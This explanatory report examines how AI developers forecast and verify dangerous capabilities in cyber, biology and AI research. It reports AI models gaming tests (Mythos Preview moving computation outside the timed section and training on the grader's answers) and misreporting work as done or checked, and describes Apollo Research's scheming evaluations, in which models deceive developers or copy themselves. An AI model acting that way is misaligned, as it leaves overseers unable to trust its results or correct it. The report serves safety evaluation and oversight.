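Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyberattack alert. Fortune reported that Google published the model card three weeks after the preview, when the public could already use the model. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google said that revisions over the next few months might produce a model at the critical level, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. The warning covered a specific area and a rough period but included no probability.

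The alert depended largely on 12 hard challenges, each covering one difficult step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. The number of attempts ranges from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges it solved, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both without the shortcuts.

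Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy for models soon, and had worked with an outside company on 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. That prediction was correct and useful, because a score of 11 out of 12 leaves little room to measure further progress. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, which Google DeepMind took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

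A score of zero does not show how far below, though. A model with a 20% chance of solving each challenge, independently of the others, would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Forecasters also had very little to extrapolate from, since one set was nearly saturated and no challenge in the other had been solved yet.

Requiring more than individual skills makes sense because automating one part of an attack can leave most of its cost in place. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases. It asked one or two experts per attack what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If writing the exploit made up 30% of an attack's cost (an invented figure), automating that phase completely would still leave the attacker with the other 70%. The experts' estimates are themselves forecasts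 of AI progress, so a mistake in them could lead the company to misjudge how dangerous a given test score is.

The alert was still on in August 2026, about 13 months after Google's warning about the next few months. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattack than Gemini 3 Pro, but Google assessed both it and Gemini 3.7 Flash as below the critical level. The warning wasn't wrong, because it had said only that a model might reach that level, but an alert that stays on for more than a year no longer helps anyone decide when to act.

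Companies can also reach different verdicts on similar models. In the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The two have similar scores on a composite index of general ability (56 and 57) and a test of programming in a command-line terminal (85.8% and 87.4%). OpenAI rated Terra High in cyberattack, while Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached the company's own critical level.

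Two models with similar general scores may not be equally good at hacking, and developers also set different thresholds. OpenAI's High level includes meaningful help with complex intrusions. Google DeepMind's critical level requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two developers with equally capable models could therefore both be right even if they made opposite predictions about crossing their own thresholds.

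### Biology: on, off and on again

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert. According to a summary by the AI Agent Index, Google concluded that no current Gemini model "consistently or completely" enabled progress through the key bottleneck stages. In August 2025, about four months after the preview of 2.5 Pro, Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that uses much more computation per answer. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that the company reviewed Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. Deep Think reached the alert, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not.

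This was close to the failure the buffer is supposed to prevent. One model was below the alert threshold, and a few months later another was above it and possibly at the critical level. If the later analysis had found that the second model had reached the critical level, the alert would have provided no lead time.

In November, three months after the August alert, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than its predecessors on a set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. The company had revised its framework in September. The old critical level was about significantly assisting a low-resourced actor, while the new one also requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind considered the new definition better calibrated to real harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.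 Because the definition changed, the August and November results can't be compared directly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the alert, even though SecureBio found that it outperformed every human expert who had taken its virology test. It was the first frontier model SecureBio had tested to do so. A model can therefore become very knowledgeable about virology without setting off the alert. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's verdict, since the company treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

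The next model to set it off was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line. Some of the experts who tested the model obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence", because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details, which a novice might not know how to do. This conclusion would be less secure if a later model needed less steering or if someone published instructions for steering.

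Google DeepMind did not run a full set of tests on every model. In its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), it reasoned that the model was "unlikely to reach any CCLs" (critical capability levels) because it had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran extra tests only for cyberattack. The company used similar reasoning for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, based on the results for 3.7 Flash. These predictions about finished models save work, but they can fail if a dangerous ability improves without much change in the results the company uses to compare models.

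In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not yet critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, objects that the company doesn't clearly distinguish "significant" from "severe" harm for CBRN risks. Without a clear distinction, it will be hard to check a prediction that a model will cross one level but not the other.

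### AI research, manipulation and stealth

No model in the table reached an alert for automated AI research. Google DeepMind measures progress towards it with RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, on which the human reference solution scores 1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 three months later. On one task, the newer model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

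Both averages were below the alert threshold, but the card does not give the threshold score. An outsider can see a gain of 0.23 in three months but cannot estimate when a model will trigger the alert. At that pace, a model would just reach a threshold of 1.5 in another three months, but would take nearly two years to reach a threshold of 3.

A model can score well on RE-Bench and still be far from either critical level. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost. It reaches the second if it has already been part of a substantial acceleration of AI progress, so the company could confirm that level only afterwards. That makes an early indicator like RE-Bench more important. In August 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but not combine them into a whole research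 project without human help.

To test for harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind compares people who talk to a chatbot with people who read flashcards of common arguments. In its study of Gemini 3 Pro, which had 610 participants, the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 relative to the flashcards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same maximum, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was also below the alert threshold. A forecast of little change would have been fairly accurate here.

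Progress was much less smooth in situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Extrapolating from earlier scores on those three would not have predicted the jump. The model still stayed below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were uneven.

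### Gemini 4 and the length of the warning

On September 30, 2026, Google restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company can restrict access as a precaution, so this doesn't by itself show that Argon had reached a critical level. If Argon did reach the critical level for cyberattack, the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came almost a year and a half earlier. That would be far more notice than OpenAI gave before its first Critical model, although Google had thought the level might be only months away.

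Google DeepMind was more definite about AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the end-to-end research process, but it also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. This is consistent with earlier models not having triggered an alert, but the partial automation is a reason not to assume the same of the next few models.

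Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's safety approach for Argon on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Fifteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced its successor in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. At that pace, an assumption that holds until the next regular round of tests may have to cover more than one flagship model.

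By Google DeepMind's own assessment, its assumption about models below an alert held every time from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash. There were about seven such cases, three for CBRN weapons, two for AI research and two for manipulation. Even if the assumption failed one time in five, there would be a 21% chance of seven successes in a row. The cases also aren't independent, because they involve the same few models. Anyone who predicted "not critical" every time would have had the same record. So far, then, there is very little evidence that the alerts distinguish safe intervals from dangerous ones.

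### Meta, Amazon and xAI

Counting public misses would make a company that made no public predictions look like the best forecaster, because it would have no recorded mistakes. For Meta, Amazon and xAI, the main question is whether they have said anything specific enough to count as a prediction.

Meta and Amazon do have thresholds. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In its 2025 framework, Meta defined its highest level by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" makes forecasting harder, because the classification depends on what other tools exist by then. Meta could predict its own model's abilities perfectly and still get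 the classification wrong if a rival released something similar first.

Amazon's 2025 framework sets critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. That year the company published an evaluation of its Nova Premier model, which it judged safe to release. That judgment covers a finished model and does not predict the next one's capabilities. To compare Amazon with OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders would need a statement, made before the tests, of what Amazon expected to find.

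xAI publishes results too, but many of them measure something else. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reports answer rates of 8% and 10% on AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent. It also reports success rates of 0% and 3% for attacks that try to hijack the model. These numbers describe how the model behaves with its safeguards. xAI found, for instance, that putting its refusal policy in the model's instructions greatly reduced harmful answers. A model that refuses 92% of harmful requests might be harmless without the policy or extremely dangerous, and the refusal rate cannot distinguish the two.

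xAI's 2025 risk framework also used this kind of measure as a condition for release, requiring an answer rate below one in 20 on restricted requests. A developer can meet that target by improving its safeguards while the underlying model becomes more dangerous. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't require anyone to forecast when stronger safeguards will be necessary. xAI does test some dual-use capabilities separately, and those results would be a better starting point for a forecast.

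### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, has the clearest Chinese counterpart to Google DeepMind's alerts. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, across seven areas. The laboratory tested models from several developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. None crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

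These results are for existing models, and the laboratory cannot commit other developers to act on them. As of late 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not published their own scaling policies with capability thresholds. DeepSeek did include safety tests in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. None of the three is known to have publicly forecast when its models might become dangerous, so there is no basis for judging how well they forecast.

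Advance notice matters more for these companies in one respect, because they release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI or Google can restrict access or add a filter if it discovers a dangerous capability after release, but a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so it has to recognise the danger before releasing them.

### Reasons for saying less

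Companies explain their caution mostly by saying that these risks are hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says it can be hard to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls estimates of harm from CBRN weapons highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. It doesn't try to calculate the harm from automated AI research because it considers the scenarios "abstract, uncertain, and novel".

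These are good reasons not to publish a precise estimate of how many people a model might harm, but weaker reasons not to forecast a test score. Google DeepMind could have predicted how many of the 13 simulated attacks its next model would complete without knowing how much damage a real attack would do. Its framework already allows for such a forecast, since Google DeepMind intends, "where appropriate", to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

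Some of these companies may be making forecasts that the public never sees. Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks companies to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier. If they have complied, the AI Office in Brussels has predictions from two companies that have made almost none public.

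## Can anyone check whether a prediction came true?

To score a prediction about a dangerous capability, someone has to find out whether the model has it. This became harder in 2026 because the newest models passed most of the tests that developers built to rule out such capabilities. Developers then relied more on their own staff's judgement, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Tests that models have outgrown

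Anthropic used a set of automated tasks as rule-out tests for automated AI research. For most tasks, the company also estimated how long a person would need to reach a given score. Anthropic published these results in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Task | Highest rule-out level (human time needed) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300× (40 hours) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
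| Forecasting a time series (error, so lower is better) | Below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4× (4–8 hours) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Building a compiler | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Suite of smaller research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

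Mythos Preview passed the highest level on every task except the compiler. Anthropic did not use these results to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic left out other tasks, which have a maximum score, because they no longer distinguish recent models.

A developer could still forecast the scores in the table, since a speedup has no upper limit. If Anthropic had predicted a 350-fold speedup on the first task, anyone could have compared that with the actual 399-fold speedup. But even a perfect forecast of all six scores would not show that the company had foreseen the dangerous capability, because a high score no longer indicates how close a model is to that capability.

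The tests were likely to stop being informative early, because none of the levels represents more than 40 hours of human work, while the threshold concerns replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, who also have to manage vague projects that last for weeks. The tests can neither rule out nor demonstrate the capability for models in the wide range between the two. Some of the levels were also rough guesses. Anthropic explained in its February Risk Report that the 0.6 level for the suite of research tasks came from the suite designer's judgement. If the designer had chosen 0.62, both Opus models would have stayed below it.

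Biology has the same problem. Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two long virology tasks, both above the 80% that Anthropic treats as concerning. It scored 57% on virology questions with images, where human experts average 22%. The obvious next step would be to build what the model designs and see whether it works, but Anthropic could not do that before launching Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The evidence on that model conflicted, and Anthropic placed it near its threshold for novel weapons. In one exercise, graders judged that two-person teams using the model did 40 to 95 working days' worth of work in two days. But the model also carried out plans after detecting flaws in them.

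Anthropic now assumes that a model as strong as Mythos 5 has crossed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't. A forecast that the next model will get this classification is almost certain to come true, so a correct one would show no forecasting skill. Forecasts of cyberattack results, such as Mythos Preview's working exploits for Firefox, are easier to check.

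### Judging a model by daily use

Without the task results, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily use of Mythos Preview. The executive in charge of the scaling policy reached the verdict by talking to employees and watching their research, so a forecaster would have had to predict one person's judgement. Anthropic called that judgement informed but conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

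The company published some of the model's failures to show what that impression was based on. In one case, a user caught four factual errors in a long technical tutorial the model had written. When the user asked for a triple-check, the model found four more, including a function it had invented. In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's software accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers before a quick test settled the question.

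A few chosen examples of these mistakes can't show how often a model makes them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic counted the mistakes in a sample of 886 everyday uses and drew its examples from that sample. The model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 cases (4.6%) and wrongly reported work as done or checked in 16 (1.8%). In one of these, it called a software release healthy after checking for only one type of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

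A developer could predict, for example, that its next model will state guesses as fact in fewer than 3% of uses. But staff probably give better models harder work, which would keep the rate up even as the model improved. Anthropic also used Claude to find the failures, so a better Claude might find more of them.

CoBench, Anthropic's internal research test, can still measure further progress. It tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% in August, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

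Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. This keeps the test hard, but it also lowers Mythos Preview's score, which probably exaggerates how much later models have improved on it. Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview may be partly due to this selection.

### Results that depend on the set-up

Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup on the low-level code task with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. A forecast of at least 300-fold would have been wrong with the first scaffold and right with the second. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffolding software improved the result on this task about as much as moving up a generation of models.

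Some set-up problems are mistakes that a developer discovers only later. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once), even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and corrected the scores. The corrections did not change its verdicts, which it had already published two months earlier. Anthropic also found that its grading of Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, had marked some successful answers as wrong.

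Errors can also make a model look too strong. On the language-model training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs and had people check the top scores. Anyone checking whether a prediction came true would need to do the same.

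In 2024, an Anthropic employee admitted that the company had not fully drawn out its models' abilities in testing. Published scores suggest how much a model's measured ability can depend on the testing method. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the 0.30 difference between their scores for the same model is ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind initially reported about 0.15 for a model on its AI research test, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

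Outside testers face limits too. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers had little time, and the model could run only a limited number of experiments. It might have found the fifth insight with more time, so its score is a lower bound.

### Warning signs that did not warn

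If nobody can measure a dangerous capability directly, a developer can test for a simpler ability that ought to appear first. Early-warning systems such as Google DeepMind's alerts depend on this approach. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare attempt to check whether it works. Apollo tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's or user's.

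In May 2024, Apollo Research built early-warning tests for reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows, two abilities that it thought scheming would require. In one test of the first ability, a model has to send an email containing a certain word, but a filter garbles that word whenever the model writes it. The model must notice this and change the filter. In one test of the second, the model orders supplies for a gender-reveal party and has to delete two emails so that the parent doesn't learn the baby's sex early. Apollo Research used these tests in its assessment for OpenAI's GPT-4o system card.

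In December 2024, Apollo Research released tests of scheming itself. In these tests, a model receives a goal, discovers that its developers want something else, and has an opportunity to deceive them or copy itself to another computer. Apollo could then compare these tests with the earlier set. It ran 22 models 100 times on each test, at three levels of difficulty, with more hints at the easier levels.

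Apollo Research first looked for an alarm rule, such as one stating that any model scoring below 0.3 on the early tests will score no more than 0.1 on scheming. For each difficulty level, it tried ten alarm levels with ten danger levels. Some combinations missed few schemers, but often only because the danger level was so high, for example 0.85, that the rule was almost trivially true. Many of the stricter, more useful rules missed models that went on to scheme.

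The early scores also predicted the later ones poorly when Apollo Research fitted a straight line to them. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were useless or misleading because many of them depended on one unusual insight, such as noticing that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero. A test that is harder to pass than the dangerous task itself will warn developers too late or not at all.

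The early tests may have measured mostly general ability. Their scores correlated at 0.82 with a general intelligence index, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. These correlations mean that general ability accounts for about 67% of the variation in the early tests' scores and 17% in the scheming tests' scores. Apollo Research suggests that the scheming tests also measure how willing a model is to scheme, which an ability test can't predict. If so, the problem lies partly in the scheming tests.

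This was a small, informal study of one organisation's tests, but most early-warning tests have had even less checking. Howe's preregistered alarm for tiny models worked far better, partly because researchers already knew which component forms before the ability. Apollo Research had only a plausible guess about what comes before scheming. It advises developers to test the dangerous capability directly wherever they can. Direct testing is easier for hacking a practice network than for making a biological weapon.

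### Asking the staff

In February 2026, with most of its automated tests saturated, Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic summarised the result in one sentence of its Risk Report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

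The respondents included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, and some had partly used earlier versions of the model. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the information about the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

The survey's answers were less uniform than Anthropic's summary of them implied. Five of the 16 people did not initially choose the option for "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After the follow-up, 15 people thought a replacement unlikely, and one had never answered the original question directly.

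The lowest option on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", also covered a wide range, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The difference matters for safety because even a 5% chance can justify building safeguards when a miss would be very harmful. The survey could not show whether staff who chose "Unlikely" put the chance above or below 5%.

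Following up with only some respondents can skew the result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose three people misread the question in a way that makes the model look stronger, and three others in a way that makes it look weaker. If the company asks only the first three again, it corrects their mistakes and leaves the other three mistakes in place. Questioning everyone again, or a random selection, would be fairer.

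A sample this small also can't rule out a sizeable minority view. If 18% of all technical staff thought a replacement likely, a random group of 15 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had before, but it did not do so this time.

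The share of people whose first answer was something other than "unlikely" hardly changed, from five of 16 (31%) in February to five of 18 (28%) in April, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. The April count assumes that the one and the four were different people. The published results show a rise from none of 16 to five of 18, but the February figure comes from after the follow-up. The apparent rise may therefore come entirely from the different procedure.

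The four people who answered 50% also made forecasts that can't show any skill, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. If they had answered 20% or 80%, someone could at least have compared their answers with the state of the model in July.

Anthropic has continued to judge its models well short of replacing its researchers, including in its card for the later model Mythos 5.1. But by August 2026, according to Mowshowitz, many of its engineers thought the company might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months.

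### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside review published in May, concludes that the February survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the wide "unlikely" option and the selective follow-up. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

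The wording of the survey may also have steered people. Employees read in the opening line that Anthropic would rely heavily on their answers when deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next safety level. The label above the main question described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the label to say so. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because people's answers to similar questions had been poorly calibrated in its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity.

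Some of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields, but gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated first. It also focused on full automation, although progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

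METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated much of a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report.

Anthropic's prediction about Opus 4.6 seems to have been correct, although the survey provided little evidence for it. METR's best evidence came after the release. Its official review ran from March 6 to April 27, by which time most of the survey's three-month window had passed. Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since February. A check that depends on months of use can improve the next forecast, but it comes too late for the decision it was supposed to support.

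METR's review led to some changes. The original version of METR (2026) listed Anthropic's counting of a missing answer as a no among the significant problems. Anthropic was expected to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in scaffolding, so METR removed both points from a second version. The April card for Mythos Preview also gave the staff's first answers without follow-up. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of objections two weeks earlier, but Anthropic did not say whether the list prompted this change.

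### Verdicts without reasons

Critics complain more broadly that developers publish test scores and declare a model safe without explaining how the scores support that verdict. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and was close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI rated the model below High without explaining which results would have led to a High rating. Around the same time, Google DeepMind's published evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro and biological weapons included scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison.

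To check a prediction against a test result, a reader needs to know what score counts as dangerous. Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that OpenAI's next model would be dangerous at hacking. OpenAI's Deep Research system had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't specify what score would indicate danger. A later score of 85% could therefore have counted for or against the prediction.

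Companies have since become more specific in some areas. In September 2026, OpenAI published a threshold for concern beside each of Astra's scores on four laboratory tests. Anthropic now states in advance what result on each biology test it would consider notable. It also reports how many people were in each group of the virus-protocol trial: 10 used Opus 4.6, 12 used Mythos Preview and 6 had only the internet. But Google DeepMind still doesn't publish the score that would trigger its alert for AI research. And even clear thresholds for each test don't show how a company combines the results into one verdict, particularly when they conflict.

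### How to set a prediction that others can score

The most detailed proposal is Chan's prediction evaluations, in which a developer predicts test results without running the tests. A regulator would make these tests different from those the developer has already run, for instance by covering other chemical weapons or giving the model web access. If the developer predicted badly, the regulator could require more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improved.

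If a model fails 18 of 20 tasks, someone who predicts failure every time will get 18 right, while someone who guesses at random has only about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. Chan's comparison with less informed outsiders is therefore an important part of the design. Chan also warns that if a regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate. The regulator could grade their reasoning as well as their answers, or check whether they consistently predict too high.

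Chan himself raises a more basic objection, that a developer unsure what its tests prove could run more of them. This objection is strong for a finished model but much weaker for one that doesn't exist yet, because a forecast is then the only option.

For others to check a forecast about a future model, the developer would have to register it before testing, and preferably before training. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's coding scores. The developer would write down the probabilities, the exact test and the date, and deposit them with an outside party. It would also have to fix the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget, since changing these can change the result.

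A forecast about "our next model" also needs to specify which model that is. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", so a company could wait to see which version fitted its forecast and call that one the next model. It is safer to forecast the best result from any model in wide internal use by a certain date.

CoBench would suit such a forecast, because current models score well below its upper end. The question could be: "On June 30, 2027, what will be the highest CoBench score of any model in general use inside Anthropic, with one attempt per problem and the software used in August 2026?" The table gives invented forecasts from the company and from outsiders who know only the published scores. Suppose the result is 74%.

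| Will the score be above… | Company's probability | Outsiders' probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%? | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 70%? | 0.70 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 80%? | 0.30 | 0.10 | No |
| 85%? | 0.20 | 0.05 | No |

The company's average Brier score is 0.058 and the outsiders' is 0.116, so the company's inside knowledge halved the error. One question is weak evidence, because its four parts depend on the same score and tend to be right or wrong together. A pattern might emerge after a dozen questions on different tests. The last row is also useful to a safety team, because 85% is the level Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers. A 20% chance of reaching it would justify preparing now if being caught unprepared would be much worse than the effort of preparing.

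For staff surveys, METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wants more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes would take almost no extra effort. If employees gave exact percentages and each response carried a name or code, a company could also learn over several models which employees forecast well.

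Some questions will still end without a clear verdict. A forecaster can allow for this by giving separate probabilities that the tests will demonstrate a capability, rule it out, or do neither. If a company put 60% on "neither", it would have a good reason to build a better test before training the model. An outsider should also record each verdict at the time, because companies sometimes revise their verdicts. Mowshowitz notes that in August, Anthropic retroactively changed one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

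### Indicators that move earlier, and people to check them

METR also suggests tracking measures that change before a finished model shows a new ability, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Because the level stays fixed, the measure doesn't saturate as models improve.

Suppose efficiency triples each year, and AI doubles the pace so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead. After three months, efficiency would be 1.7 times its starting value rather than 1.3 times. A company that could measure efficiency to within about 10% would notice the change within one quarter, long before a yearly trend became visible. But a faster pace can also come from better ideas or more staff, and knowing the pace isn't enough to predict which dangerous ability will appear next.

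Anthropic was already doing something similar in February. It estimated how much more computation its previous model would have needed to match the new one, and concluded that progress had been steady over the past year or so. Anthropic had "low confidence" in this estimate and called the work early-stage. Within weeks, its staff were using Mythos Preview, which broke the trend. Comparing finished models can show a jump only after the better model exists, so an early indicator would have to rely on smaller experiments done before the main training run.

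Outside reviewers would be a natural choice to hold and score the forecasts, and METR already does related work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. But such reviews are still voluntary. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its February report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not requested one for the August edition.

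Writing the forecasts would probably take a few days of staff time per model. Most of the cost would be in the tests. A company would have to run some of them twice, once with the old set-up so that the result could be compared with the forecast, and once with the best set-up so that it didn't underestimate the danger. It would also need questions that had never appeared in training data, and human scores to set the levels. One test of biological sequence design would be suitable for forecasting, because a partner of Anthropic had results from 57 skilled people, the data were unpublished, and Mythos Preview still fell short of the best person.

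The forecasts could show competitors how large a jump a company expects, and details of weapons tests could help attackers. A reviewer could reduce both problems by keeping the forecasts sealed until the model's release and publishing only the scores for the most sensitive tests. If Anthropic had deposited a forecast before training Mythos Preview, readers of the April card could have learned how much of the jump the company had expected.

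## Do outside forecasters predict better than the developers?

Developers rarely publish forecasts that anyone can score, but outsiders do. They have used surveys, expert panels and simple trend lines to make numerical predictions of what AI would be able to do by a certain date. The accuracy of these predictions shows how well progress can be predicted without inside knowledge, and developers should be able to do at least as well.

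### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter publisher AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers of the 421 who took part. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half of all respondents predicting that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

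| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

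The crowd's median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 7 to 20 points off on the others. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve that was about as accurate as the crowd. Their "best" forecasts for January 2026 were 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 66% on Cybench.

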